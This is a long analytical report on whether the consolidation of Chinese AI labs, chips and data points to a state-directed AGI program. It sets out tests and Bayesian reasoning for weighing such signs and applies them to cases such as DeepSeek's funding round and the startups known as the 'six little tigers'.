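# State Consolidation of AI Labs and Compute as a Sign of a National AGI Program

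## What state consolidation of AI is and why governments watch it

State consolidation of AI means a government putting AI labs, chips, data centers or data under fewer owners or under common direction. Other governments watch for it because it may be the visible part of a single state-directed effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, though it may also be ordinary industrial policy. Two events in China in October 2026 could be interpreted either way. On October 20 the central government founded China National Data Group, a state company, to develop the country's data and supply some of it to the AI industry, according to Xinhua's *Economic Watch* (2026). That month state investors, including the telecom carriers China Mobile and China Telecom, also joined a funding round at DeepSeek, China's best-known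 AI lab, according to registration records reported in Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026).

The company set up to develop China's data market and the state's share in DeepSeek can both be explained without a national AGI program. Beijing has classed data as a factor of production, alongside land, labor and capital, since 2020, and the data company fits that policy. DeepSeek needed money, and Gonzalez (2026), in *China's AI leader DeepSeek raises $15B*, reports that analysts took the round as preparation for a stock market listing. Anyone who already suspects a national program, however, will see the state taking hold of training data and a share in a leading lab within a few weeks.

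### What a frontier lab needs

A frontier lab trains models meant to match or beat the best in the world. Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, using a very large body of examples. The lab splits this work among thousands of specialized chips, which must sit close together or have very fast links because they constantly exchange partial results. Models also keep growing. An analyst cited in Global Times' *DeepSeek plans to raise $15b in new funding round* (2026) believed that DeepSeek was already training a model with more than 2 trillion parameters, and expected most leading Chinese models to reach 5 to 8 trillion within a year. Spending on computing could then rise several times over.

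The chips need electricity. *China's Approach to AI* (Yu, 2026) puts China's energy capacity at twice that of the United States and describes wind, solar and nuclear projects that planners now design together with clusters of data centers. A lab also needs some of the few researchers who know how to keep a large training run from failing. It needs data: text, computer code, images, and increasingly records from factories, hospitals and offices that are not on the open internet. A lab must pay for all of this years before its product earns any money. In early 2025, Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud company, committed 380 billion yuan (about $52 billion) over three years to its AI and cloud building program.

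Consolidation might matter for AGI because the largest training run a country can carry out depends on the largest set of chips under one lab's control. The national total is a poor guide to that. The newsletter ChinaTalk cited estimates that China added more than a million AI chips in 2024, in theory enough for several clusters of 100,000, the scale at which American companies were then building. But the owners had spread them over many smaller clusters, many of which were underused. A government that brought such chips together could in principle attempt a larger training run than any of its companies could. Bringing researchers together could help in a similar way, since rival labs keep their results from one another and repeat each other's failed experiments.

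Pooling also has a drawback, because it closes off competing approaches. DeepSeek began as an obscure offshoot of the hedge fund High-Flyer, which funded it entirely. An official choosing a national champion in 2023 would have been unlikely to pick it. Nobody knows whether larger training runs alone lead to AGI. If they don't, a state that has committed its computing power to one approach may end up further behind than one that let ten companies try.

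### The Chinese bodies involved

Several Chinese government bodies each have some control over AI, but no single ministry is in charge. The State Council, the country's cabinet, supervises these bodies, and the Politburo, the leadership of the Communist Party, has authority over them and the State Council.

The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) is the economic planner and oversees both computing infrastructure and data policy, according to the newsletter issue *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026). Its influence on AI has grown. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) points out that the NDRC signed the 2023 rules on generative AI second, after the internet regulator and ahead of five other agencies, and signature order is one measure of rank in the Chinese bureaucracy. The National Data Administration, which the government set up under the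 NDRC in 2023, drafts rules for sharing and trading data and works on the project to link data centers across the country. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) regulates manufacturing, telecoms and software, and funds technical projects in those fields.

The State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission (SASAC) exercises the owner's rights over the central enterprises, the state companies that the central government administers directly. *新央企“国家数据集团”成立* (陈, 2026, in Chinese) reports that the notice founding the data company gives SASAC this role on behalf of the State Council. China Mobile and China Telecom also belong to central enterprises, so both of the October events involve companies under SASAC. The Ministry of Commerce runs foreign trade policy and China's own export controls, which gives it a say over sales of Chinese AI technology abroad.

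Provinces and cities have their own budgets and ambitions. Singer and Sheehan write that after the State Council published a national AI plan in 2017, provinces and cities drew up local strategies, built research parks and offered subsidies, each hoping to become a national hub. Liaoning, an industrial province in the northeast, wants an AI industry worth 100 billion yuan by 2027. The results have often been wasteful. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China describes local governments racing to build data centers with little regard for power supply or demand. A city that announces an AGI program may be following a signal from Beijing, or it may just be competing with other cities.

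### Does Beijing pursue AGI as a single goal?

Nearly everyone agrees that China's leaders want a strong AI industry, but people disagree about whether those leaders want AGI in particular and whether they have arranged the country's resources to get it.

In *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, written for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, Johnson (2025) argues from official documents that AGI is a "top-priority project" of China's increasingly centralized planning system. China's 2017 AI plan already listed the theory of general AI among its research goals. The city of Beijing backed an institute for general AI in 2020, and in 2023 it adopted measures to pool computing from several cloud providers, open up training data and explore "new paths toward AGI". Anhui province had its own three-year plan, and Shanghai divided AGI into subfields in April 2025.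 That June, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) told its units to coordinate the development of general and industry-specific models. In August, the State Council issued guidelines for "AI+", the drive to use AI throughout the economy, with milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035. Johnson sees deployment and frontier research as parts of one strategy, so he does not treat the many official references to factories and hospitals as evidence against an interest in AGI.

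The local programs are well documented, but concluding from them that AGI is a central priority takes much more interpretation. Johnson grants that President Xi Jinping's 2018 speech to the Politburo on AI did not use the term "AGI", and he infers a "tacit endorsement" from another Xi speech in April 2025. He fairly describes the capabilities covered by the AI+ guidelines as "AGI-adjacent", but that leaves open whether AGI itself is a central priority.

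In early 2025, ChinaTalk presented the argument as a debate between a Believer and a Skeptic, and judged that the Skeptic had the stronger case. The Skeptic noted that China's much-advertised "AI megaproject" came to about $300 million, which officials divided among dozens of small research projects. The Politburo first mentioned AGI in spring 2023. A few months later, an article in the Party's newspaper explained the term as AI that can handle many kinds of task, and did not suggest it would be smarter than people. MIIT then put AGI on a list of topics for funding, alongside the metaverse and humanoid robots, and the projects aimed for data centers of 1,024 chips, about one percent the size of the American clusters. ChinaTalk found "no centralized push", but said it would change its mind if the government or major investors radically centralized resources and changed their tone in public.

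Part of that case is out of date, because the shortage of capital that the Skeptic relied on no longer holds for at least one lab. At the time, DeepSeek had no outside investors and the highest estimate of its value was $10 billion. After its October 2026 funding round, it was valued at about $92 billion. But more money does not by itself show who decides what DeepSeek trains.

Johnson and the Skeptic disagree less about the facts than about what should count. One looks mainly at declared aims, the other at whether chips and money have been pooled. Both could be right, since a state can want AGI and still leave companies to compete for it. Yu describes a similar arrangement in China, calling it "managed pluralism" and summing it up with an official slogan: "The government builds the stage, enterprises put on the show". The state plans the power stations, decides where data centers go, guarantees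 demand for Chinese chips through its purchasing rules and steers the training of engineers, while the companies compete with each other. Charles Sun of Yale, in the DigiChina collection, gives examples of how the state steers companies. The Ministry of Finance has proposed a 20 percent advantage for domestic products when public buyers compare bids, and subsidies have reportedly cut electricity costs by up to half for some data centers that run on Chinese chips. In his view, the state makes going along with its goals the cheapest choice for firms rather than directing them to build specific models.

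If this account is right, a government can pool the inputs to AI quite thoroughly while the labs remain rivals, so the pooling of one input is weak evidence of a national AGI program. But the account describes the whole system and could leave out a change at a single lab.

Beijing's most authoritative recent statement is the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030 and was published in March 2026, five months after Johnson's article. The plan mentions AI 52 times, by one count in the DigiChina collection, compared with six in the previous plan. It mentions AGI in only one clause, which Johanna Costigan translates in the same collection as the "exploration of development pathways toward general-purpose AI". She notes that the Chinese term, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, is broader than the English one and can refer to a tool's range of uses. The clause comes at the end of a sentence that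 first encourages work on AI agents, robots and several other lines of research, and it gives no date, budget or responsible ministry. The plan calls only for exploring even the very large computing clusters that a frontier program would need. The government's 2026 work report, which sets priorities for one year, does not mention AGI.

*AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* describes the clause as new but deliberately cautious; the term had not appeared in a national document of this rank since the Politburo's remark in 2023. The clause gives some support to Johnson's view of where policy is heading. The rest of the plan, which is mostly about putting AI to use, supports the other side. The German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* interprets it as ranking broad deployment above an exclusive focus on the frontier. A published plan is limited evidence, however, because a government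 that had decided to concentrate its best chips on one lab would have good reasons to keep that decision secret.

### What either mistake would cost

If a national AGI program exists and foreign governments overlook it, a lab with priority access to the country's chips could advance well beyond what its public releases suggest. By the time the gap became obvious, those governments would have little room left to negotiate limits or to ask how the developers test for dangerous behavior. Johnson also sees a political risk, because success would let the Party shape how the most capable systems behave and the terms on which other countries get them.

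Governments can also make the opposite mistake of seeing a program where there is none and starting one in response. This could happen in Washington. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, senior members of the Biden administration grew increasingly concerned about AGI after ChatGPT was released in November 2022. Two years later, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on the security implications of relations with China, recommended that Congress establish and fund a "Manhattan Project-like" program to race to and acquire AGI. The United States started the original Manhattan Project, which secretly built the atomic bomb during the Second World War, partly out of fear that Germany was building one. The German effort turned out to be small. If the United States started an AGI program because of a similar misjudgment,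 China would face a real rival program and could well respond by concentrating its chips and labs, as the Americans had wrongly believed it was already doing.

Talk of an AGI race can do damage even if no national program starts. An article in The Wire China argues that such talk hampers international cooperation on AI, and that the race so far is between American companies, which invoke the "spectre of Chinese AGI" when they lobby against regulation. The article advocates such cooperation, and an alarm that benefits companies may still be true. But their interest in it is a reason to check the alarm against chips, contracts and ownership records before acting on it.

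## Setting the question: what a single program would look like and how to weigh a sign of it

A single national AGI program, in the strict sense, decides what to train and has priority access to the country's chips, researchers and data. From that definition, this report draws four tests for any merger, state share purchase or other act of consolidation. Does the state decide what the lab trains (control)? Does the effort take resources away from other uses (diversion)? Do rival efforts stop (exclusivity)? Is the goal AGI (aim)? These tests have no official standing.

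A full program passes all of these tests, but an ordinary project can pass one or two. A government laboratory that is trying to build AGI and competes with private companies for chips would pass the tests of control and aim, but it would not be a single program because it would only add one more competitor in the country.

### What counts as passing

An act of consolidation passes the control test if it lets a government body order or forbid a lab's next large training run against the wishes of the lab's managers. Public evidence could include voting rights in a company's registration documents, state appointments to its management, or a contract that pays for a particular model. A shareholding without such rights fails the test. China's rules on what a chatbot may tell the public also fail, because they govern a model's release and leave the company to choose what it trains. Control is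 the hardest of the four tests to check from outside, because an official can give an instruction by telephone.

Diversion occurs when the state decides to give the effort chips, electricity or people that others would have used. Spending new money on new chips doesn't count. Signs of diversion would include cloud companies' chip orders arriving late or not at all, a sudden rise in the price of rented computing, or well-known researchers leaving several employers at about the same time. A shortage caused by export controls could produce most of these signs too, so the test also needs evidence that one buyer got what the others lost.

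Exclusivity requires the other labs capable of a frontier training run to stop frontier training or continue it only as part of the joint effort. Outsiders can check this fairly well because labs release models and publish papers, and a lab that has stopped frontier training eventually has no new frontier work to show. A merger of two companies is weak evidence of exclusivity if three others continue independently. A lab may also stop because it has run out of money, which is not evidence of the state's intentions.

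The aim test is whether the joint effort is meant to produce a general system rather than chips, factory software or surveillance tools. Charters, tenders and job advertisements can help, but they are often ambiguous because the Chinese term for AGI is broad. *China's Advanced AI Research* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2022), written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, found the same broad usage in hundreds of Chinese documents. A very large training run for a general-purpose model is therefore better evidence than the name of an institute.

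### Four models of a single effort

The most detailed picture of a Chinese program is fictional. *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, has China's leader commit to a push for AGI in mid-2026. The state begins nationalizing AI research then, which takes about a year. The best researchers eventually join a collective led by an invented company, DeepCent, and are to move to a secure zone at the Tianwan nuclear power plant, where the state is building a huge data center.

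In the scenario, the collective uses almost 50 percent of China's AI compute in mid-2026. The zone gets over 80 percent of new chips at that point and more than 90 percent by the end of the year. The remaining compute runs recommendation systems and other everyday services, or sits in clusters too small and scattered to be much use. By February 2027 the zone holds 40 percent of China's compute. By August DeepCent uses almost all of China's compute, and more than half of it is at Tianwan.

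That effort would pass all four tests by 2027, but it would have been much harder to recognize in its first summer. According to a footnote, the companies share only ideas at first, while they finish their own work, and start sharing trained models and dividing tasks among their data centers later in the year. This is slightly hard to reconcile with the claim that the collective already has almost half the compute. An observer in mid-2026 would have seen labs still operating under their own names. The best clues would have been the chip deliveries and a building site with far more electrical capacity than its chips could use.

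The real summer of 2026 looked different. ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026), a digest of Chinese technology news, reports that big Chinese companies were increasingly buying export-controlled Nvidia chips directly, and that DeepSeek's founder kept full voting control in a funding round that included government money. A state sending four-fifths of new chips to one site would be unlikely to leave its companies to buy their own. The founder's formal voting control is weaker evidence against a single program, since it doesn't rule out informal pressure.

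Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, describes how the United States government might organize such a project, without taking a position on whether it will or should. Congress would grant legal authority to a board of technical experts. The board would control the lab, regardless of who owned it, by voting at a series of checkpoints: before the main training run, after it, before staff use the model for their own research, and before the model gets access to further systems or computing power.

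Hastings-Woodhouse also points out that a government could gain exclusivity without nationalizing any company. The Defense Production Act lets the president compel companies to accept defense contracts and control the distribution of essential supplies. If the project used those powers to monopolize the necessary chips, nobody else could do a frontier training run. She acknowledges that lawyers and officials might well dispute this use of the act. But if it happened, the other labs could keep their names, owners and offices, and an observer who checked only ownership records would miss it. An American project of this kind would at least leave a public trace in the law that set up its board, while a Chinese one might not.

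China has already publicly merged one strategic industry. In August 2016 it founded the Aero Engine Corporation of China, with registered capital of 50 billion yuan ($7.5 billion) and 96,000 employees. Zhao (2016), in *New aircraft engine firm to lift sector*, reports that Xi Jinping sent a written instruction for the founding ceremony, and that a senior engineer at the company saw its creation as proof that China would mobilize all the resources needed.

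Outsiders had expected the new engine company for most of a year before its launch. In October 2015, three listed subsidiaries of the Aviation Industry Corporation of China (AVIC), the state aircraft maker, suspended trading in their shares because of a restructuring that China Daily (2015) described as "long-speculated". Perrett, in *China Looks Close To Creating Aero-Engine Company*, correctly inferred from the suspensions that the company was coming. A state newspaper reported that a new firm under the central government would become the parent of the three, according to South China Morning Post's *Engine making units of China's Avic set to be spun off*. In March 2016, AVIC said it was finalizing a 129 billion yuan merger of its engine businesses, according to Reuters' *China Launches State-Owned Aircraft Engine Maker* (2016). The aim was also public. Turbomachinery Magazine's *China launches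 $6.5 billion aero engine firm* lists aircraft engines and gas turbines among the top 10 of the 100 projects in that period's five-year plan.

The merger changed less than its size suggests. AVIC had developed and made all of the country's aircraft engines, so the state was moving businesses it already controlled into a new company, and no independent rival had to stop work. Airlines kept using foreign engines. Ten years later, *C919距离用上国产发动机，又近了一步* (于, 2026, in Chinese) reports that the CJ-1000A, the engine intended for China's C919 airliner, has completed most of its tests but still lacks certification, which industry insiders expect in 2027 or 2028. The C919s now in service use engines from an American-French joint venture. Progress can evidently be slow even after a large merger with the leader's personal backing.

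China's effort to build its own advanced lithography machine was far less visible. These machines use light to print circuits onto silicon, and the most advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that use it. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) reported that a team in Shenzhen had completed a prototype early that year. It could generate EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government wanted chips from it by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. Huawei coordinated a nationwide effort by companies and state institutes that involved thousands of engineers. Former ASML employees worked under false names, and Huawei kept its teams apart so that none knew what the others were doing. Reuters relied heavily on unnamed sources, but several had direct knowledge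 of the work.

Some of this was already public. Government documents listed signing bonuses starting at 3 to 5 million yuan for chip experts working abroad. A state optics institute advertised "uncapped" salaries for lithography researchers on its website. A team under ASML's former head of light source technology filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months. An observer could have inferred from these signs that China was working hard on EUV, but probably not that a prototype existed or that Huawei was coordinating the effort. In April 2025, when the prototype was already complete, ASML's chief executive said that China would need "many, many years" to develop the technology. He may still be right about commercial machines, since Reuters reported in 2026 that the prototype was years from production.

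Of the four tests, the lithography effort meets the one for control, because the government ran it, and it shows some diversion, because Huawei moved employees into it from elsewhere. Whether rival efforts stopped is unclear, and the aim was to make chips, not AGI. An AGI program could borrow its methods, but the computing would be harder to hide than a machine on one factory floor. AI Futures Project, discussing how to verify a possible treaty, says that large data centers are hard to miss. Satellite pictures could reveal the building and its power supply, but not who was training what inside.

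### How far one sign should move an estimate

The engine merger had a public mandate, a huge workforce and Xi's support, and it had nothing to do with AGI. Similar features in an AI merger therefore can't settle the matter. What counts is how much more often a sign would appear if a program existed than if none did. The likelihood ratio expresses this as a number: the probability of the sign if a national AGI program exists, divided by its probability if none exists. It enters a simple rule:

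posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 5 percent means odds of 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. The prior odds are those an observer assigned before seeing the sign, and the posterior odds are those the observer should assign afterward.

Suppose the observer starts with a 5 percent probability that a program exists. (All the figures here are illustrative, not estimates for China.) The observer then sees a sign that would appear in 80 percent of worlds with a program and 60 percent of worlds without one. State money in a leading lab might be such a sign. The likelihood ratio is 80/60, or about 1.33, which raises the odds from 0.053 to 0.070. The probability is now about 6.6 percent, so the observer has learned very little.

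A different sign, such as several leading labs handing their largest clusters to one operator, might appear in only 40 percent of worlds with a program but in just 2 percent of those without one. The ratio is then 20, which raises the odds from 1:19 to 20:19 and the probability from 5 percent to about 51 percent.

A 5 percent prior puts a program in 50 of 1,000 possible worlds. The state money appears in 40 of those 50 and in 570 of the other 950, so most worlds with the money have no program. The transfer of clusters appears in 20 of the 50 and 19 of the 950, so about half the worlds with a transfer have a program. A program would produce the transfer only half as often as the state money, but the transfer is much stronger evidence of one. Asking only whether a piece of news fits the idea of a program misses this difference, because state money fits a program very well but fits ordinary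 industrial policy almost as well.

The same rule applies to signs that fail to appear. The 5 percent probability falls to about 2.6 percent if the observer looks for state money in leading labs and finds none, and to about 3.1 percent if no labs hand over their clusters. Secrecy makes a missing sign even less informative, because a government that hid its program as carefully as China hid the Shenzhen prototype would keep many of the expected signs out of public view.

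The 2 percent in the second example is the weak point, because nobody has a record of past AGI programs from which to count how often labs pool their clusters for other reasons. If the true figure were 10 percent, the same sign would raise the probability only to about 17 percent. The prior matters just as much, since a prior of 1 percent with the original ratio of 20 also gives about 17 percent. Two people can therefore agree on what happened and still reach very different probabilities, so it helps to find out whether they disagree about the prior or about the strength of the sign. Several signs at once need further care, because a single policy may have produced them all.

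### CSET's proposed watchboard

In a 2022 paper, Hannas and colleagues proposed a "watchboard" that would continuously monitor public sources for signs of this sort and track who in China was taking which steps toward general AI. They hoped it would also prevent overreaction, and cited as a warning the "missile gap" of the 1950s and 1960s, the alleged Soviet lead in missiles over the United States.

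The system would start from a database of Chinese organizations and scientists, linking those who worked or published together. Software would regularly search academic databases, news and websites for 100 to 200 keywords in Chinese and English, and analysts who read Chinese would review the results. Based on the paper's list of posts, a staff of 11 could run it. The paper's insistence on Chinese-language sources is sensible, since most of the useful material never appears in English.

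The paper's appendix lists general indicators, research topics and keywords. Several general indicators concern resources: concentrations of compute, "including virtual networks"; bigger government and private budgets; new buildings; and rules that bring data back to China for training. Others concern people and organization, such as the movement of known researchers to one place, the "disappearance" of important researchers or lines of research, and "black", or secret, AI programs. If their absence had been noticed in time, the former ASML engineers working under false names in Shenzhen would have been a good example of a disappearance.

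These indicators mostly concern diversion and aim. The list has no entry for rival labs closing or merging, and little that would reveal who decides what a lab trains. These omissions are understandable because the watchboard was meant to find any serious work on general AI, whether or not it belonged to a single program. A more serious gap for this report is that the list gives no estimate of how common each indicator would be in ordinary circumstances. Budgets and buildings, for example, grow in any booming industry. Without such estimates, we can't calculate a likelihood ratio, and a long list of matches can look more alarming than it should.

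As a trial, Hannas and colleagues looked for signs that Xiamen University had revived a known AGI project that ended in 2011. They found a new AI institute, professors who had discussed AGI, and many papers written jointly with large technology companies, including 93 with Tencent. They did not find an active AGI program, but called this "likely a distinction without a difference". That conclusion is too quick, because a strong computer science department would write papers with Tencent whether or not it was working on AGI.

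Hannas and colleagues had the opposite trouble in Wuhan, where they admit they missed the opening of a large AI computing center in May 2021. That same month, a state research institute, Huawei and a local development zone announced plans for a general AI platform there. Hannas and colleagues also admit that they had earlier dismissed a possible clue as an outlier. This was a state grant of $10.2 million to a Wuhan scientist, nearly ninety times the average for the related projects they were tracking. They later regretted dismissing it, but the grant paid for a system to map whole brains, and such equipment may be expensive for reasons unrelated to AGI. To judge what the grant meant, they would have needed to compare it with the cost of other brain-mapping systems rather than with the average AI grant.

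## Judging mergers and exits: market shakeout or state direction

Labs merge, close and give up training models in any young industry, so an observer needs a way to tell ordinary failures from ones the state arranged. Five questions help, in this order:

1. Who proposed the move? Founders and investors usually negotiate for months and give commercial reasons. A ministry that announces a merger before the companies do is much stronger evidence of state direction.
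2. Who was short of money? A lab that can't pay for its next training run has a reason to leave without any official asking it to.
3. Where did the researchers and chips go? In a market shakeout they tend to scatter among several employers and cloud companies. In a national program they would go to one place.
4. Do the remaining firms still compete? They should still be training separate flagship models, hiring each other's staff and undercutting each other's prices.
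5. Did a regulator or state owner order it?

The question about a government order comes last because the answer may never become public, while an analyst can usually answer the others within months from interviews, company filings and new models. A shortage of money doesn't fully rule out a state role, because a government can cause one by blocking a company's investors or its stock listing.

### The six tigers

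In 2023 Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, ByteDance and dozens of startups were all developing large language models. Osawa and Yang report in *Chinese VC and AI Founder Predicts Shakeout in China's AI Sector* that Chinese media called this "a war of 100 models". The founder in the title is Kai-Fu Lee, a former president of Google China who had just started the lab 01.AI. By January 2025 the Chinese press had named six startups the "six little tigers": Zhipu, MiniMax, Baichuan, Moonshot, StepFun and 01.AI. Caixin (2025), a Chinese financial news outlet, put the value of each of the first four at more than 20 billion yuan (about $2.7 billion).

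01.AI was already retreating by then. In mid-December 2024 it told its infrastructure team and its pre-training team, which handled the first and most expensive stage of building a model, that it was reassigning them. Alibaba's model division made offers to the pre-training staff, and Alibaba Cloud absorbed the infrastructure team, according to KrASIA's *Kai-Fu Lee sets the record straight on 01.AI's pivot*. The two companies also set up a joint laboratory, led by Alibaba, for very large models. Sources cited in Yicai Global's *Kai-Fu Lee Denies Report His 01.AI Startup Plans to Sell Pre-Training Team* said that Alibaba had agreed on a price for about 60 people. Lee denied selling the team and declined to say whether its members could have stayed.

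Judged by the five questions, this move was commercial. Alibaba was already a major investor in 01.AI, and the two had discussed the laboratory for some time. Lee said that only technology giants could bear the cost of training the largest models, and 01.AI's revenue for 2024 was little more than 100 million yuan. No chips changed hands, because 01.AI owned none and rented its computing. From a distance, though, the move could have looked alarming. Lee said that many of his staff still dreamed of AGI and were welcome to join the new laboratory, and he called large models strategically important for China given foreign technology restrictions. The watchboard that Hannas and colleagues proposed would have picked up both remarks, along with the movement of known researchers to one place.

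01.AI then built its products on DeepSeek's free models, as The Decoder reported. According to its website, *Make AI Work*, it now offers AI agents for businesses and trains models for particular industries and governments, so it still builds models, though not at the frontier. Baichuan turned to medicine. In *阶跃星辰冲刺港股* (in Chinese), 郭 (2026) counts both companies as having left the race to build general models. A startup can sell medical AI without matching Alibaba's training budget, whereas a government gathering researchers to build AGI would have little reason to leave a team of them working on medicine. If Baichuan's general-model staff had all moved to the same lab as 01.AI's, that would have been worth investigating.

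The other four still train general models. Zhipu and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and by June investors valued them at nearly HK$500 billion and HK$150 billion. Both were also preparing to list in mainland China. Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, has since fallen behind schedule on its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, according to *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026). MiniMax released M4 in early December 2026. Its founder gave the model 50 out of 100 and blamed limited computing power, according to *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026). His complaint is weak evidence against a joint effort, because a lab inside one should have access to more chips than it could get alone, although even a national program might not have enough.

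Moonshot raised about $7.5 billion in the first eight months of 2026, according to Huxiu's *DeepSeek、智谱与Kimi，竞争前沿生存空间* (2026, in Chinese), and its Kimi K3 model has about 3 trillion parameters. Constantin, citing Reuters, writes that Moonshot has begun training on the output of Google's and Meta's models, a technique called distillation, because OpenAI and Anthropic have shut it out. A Chinese lab that shared its work with the country's other leading labs might have less need for distillation, although it could still want the output of stronger American models.

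StepFun is the hardest of the six to interpret. It builds AI into phones and cars, and its models run on more than 42 million devices. According to iFeng's *阶跃星辰被曝最快今日提交港股IPO申请，估值最高120亿美元* (2026) (in Chinese), it had revenue of about 500 million yuan in 2025, raised over 20 billion yuan in two rounds between January and May 2026, and was preparing in June to apply for a Hong Kong listing. On December 4 Reuters reported that StepFun had suspended its listing plans after the fall of Shanghai's Party secretary, Chen Jining, in an anti-corruption investigation. Regulators were widening their review of technology investments he had supported, according to a summary in cnyes' *#StepFun 新聞* (in Chinese). The chip-computing startup Infinigence also suspended its plans.

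No one has reported that StepFun must merge or stop training. But if it runs short of money in 2027 and a larger company takes over its researchers, the exit will look commercial even though a political event had closed off its funding. An observer would then have to judge whether the investigation was meant to push StepFun out, which seems unlikely now, or whether StepFun was harmed only because of who its patron was.

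### New entrants and price cuts

In March 2025 Lee predicted that only three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance, would ultimately dominate, according to Bloomberg's *AI Pioneer Sees Handful of Models Surviving US, China Shakeout* (2025). A few weeks earlier, a vice president of Alibaba Cloud had made a similar forecast for the whole world because large-scale pre-training is so expensive, as reported in TMTPost's *AI Enters 'System Battle' Phase, Pretraining to Become an Oligopoly* (2025). Both men had a stake in these forecasts, since Lee had just taken his own company out of large-scale pre-training and Alibaba hoped to be one of the survivors.

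The field has since grown. Osawa's *China's AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded*, published in The Information in October 2026, reported that the game developer miHoYo, the phone and car maker Xiaomi, and the food delivery company Meituan had begun developing their own large language models from scratch. Osawa compared this to Epic Games, Apple and DoorDash all taking on OpenAI.

Xiaomi and Meituan are serious competitors. Xiaomi released three large models in March 2026 as part of an $8.7 billion investment, and the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked one of them third among Chinese models, according to Caixin (2026). Luo Fuli, who leads Xiaomi's model work, had earlier contributed to DeepSeek's V2 model. Lin, in the national security publication *War on the Rocks*, describes other labs also hiring from their rivals. In June, Meituan disclosed that it had trained a 1.6-trillion-parameter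 model on roughly 50,000 Chinese-made chips, Tech Buzz China reported. Meituan released another model, LongCat-2.5, in November. If a national program had priority access to the country's chips, a food delivery company like Meituan would be unlikely to get 50,000 of them for its own model.

Counting labs can exaggerate how many compete at the frontier. Interconnects' *Ranking the Chinese Open Model Builders* lists 19 organizations that publish their models, but some have never tried to compete at that level. The social media company Xiaohongshu, for example, is best known in this field for a model that reads text in images.

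Price cuts also suggest a market shakeout. *Forged in a Knife Fight* (Lin, 2026) dates the start of the price war to May 2024, when ByteDance cut the price of its Doubao model by 99 percent and Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent followed within days. The price war intensified again two years later. *AI for less* (Jiang, 2026) reports that Xiaomi cut the price of one model by 99 percent in late May 2026. By mid-June, Tencent had cut the price of one of its models by nearly 70 percent, MiniMax had halved the price of its new M3 series, and Alibaba was offering its newest model at half price.

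Low chatbot prices are weaker evidence of rivalry between labs than separate training runs. Labs could secretly train a frontier model together while still competing to sell their existing products. Separate new flagship models from Zhipu, Moonshot, MiniMax, Xiaomi and Meituan are much stronger evidence against a single program, because each one takes chips and researchers that the program could use.

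A commercial shakeout may still come. Huxiu puts the combined annualized revenue of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot at only about $2 billion, against more than $100 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic. For now, investors are covering the difference. *China's AI funding surge mints a unicorn every 5 days* (Dina, 2026) describes DeepSeek's first outside funding round, which raised $7.4 billion, as part of a much wider boom. DeepSeek's founder hopes to spend the proceeds of that round and the next within half a year, according to interview notes that Huxiu cites. Labs spending at that rate could fail in large numbers as soon as investors stopped funding them, without any instruction from Beijing.

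### What Beijing has said about duplication

Chinese leaders have complained publicly about too many companies and provinces doing the same thing. In July 2025 Xi Jinping asked officials whether every province really had to develop AI, computing power and new energy vehicles. The following month an official of the NDRC, China's economic planning agency, said China should avoid disorderly competition in AI and provinces should build on their own strengths. Such self-defeating competition is usually called *neijuan*, or "involution".

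A revised Anti-Unfair Competition Law also took effect on October 15, 2025, with new offenses that include below-cost pricing on platforms, according to Gibson Dunn's *Antitrust in China*. The law evidently didn't stop AI companies from cutting prices by up to 99 percent the following May. Outsiders can't easily tell whether those prices were below cost, because the cost of running a model also fell quickly.

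Other policies give local leaders good reason to back AI labs despite the complaints. Cities issue vouchers that pay part of an AI company's bill for rented computing, typically 30 to 60 percent. American Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition* describes cities bidding against each other. A standard voucher is worth $140,000 to $200,000, but Hangzhou has offered up to $1.1 million. Beijing encouraged the vouchers in 2023, and its national AI fund requires provinces to put in matching money. Officials also win promotion by showing results in fields that the central government favors.

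Lin concludes that Beijing is "left struggling to impose coherence" on the AI market. He is persuasive about the rivalry, but public money funds part of it, since more than thirty provincial governments are backing their own favorites. The competition is therefore better evidence that the state has not chosen a single lab than that it stays out of AI. *American Affairs* similarly concludes that the central government has not yet decided on one approach to AI development.

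No public evidence shows that Beijing has ordered a model lab to merge. Wolters Kluwer's *The 2025 Comeback of Chinese Merger Control Enforcement* lists five deals that the State Administration for Market Regulation approved with conditions in 2025 and one that it prohibited, and none involved an AI lab. These decisions can't settle whether the state is directing mergers, because the regulator rules on deals that companies bring to it and doesn't arrange them. The state could merge its aircraft-engine businesses because it already controlled them. It has no such ownership of Moonshot or MiniMax, so an order to merge would probably come as private pressure, and the companies would announce the result as their own idea. The questions about money, staff and chips are therefore more useful than the list of official decisions.

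The complaints about duplication would matter more if officials went beyond telling provinces to specialize and named the labs that should survive. They could do this without a merger, for example through a rule that reserved chips or licenses for a short list of frontier developers.

### The Hygon–Sugon merger

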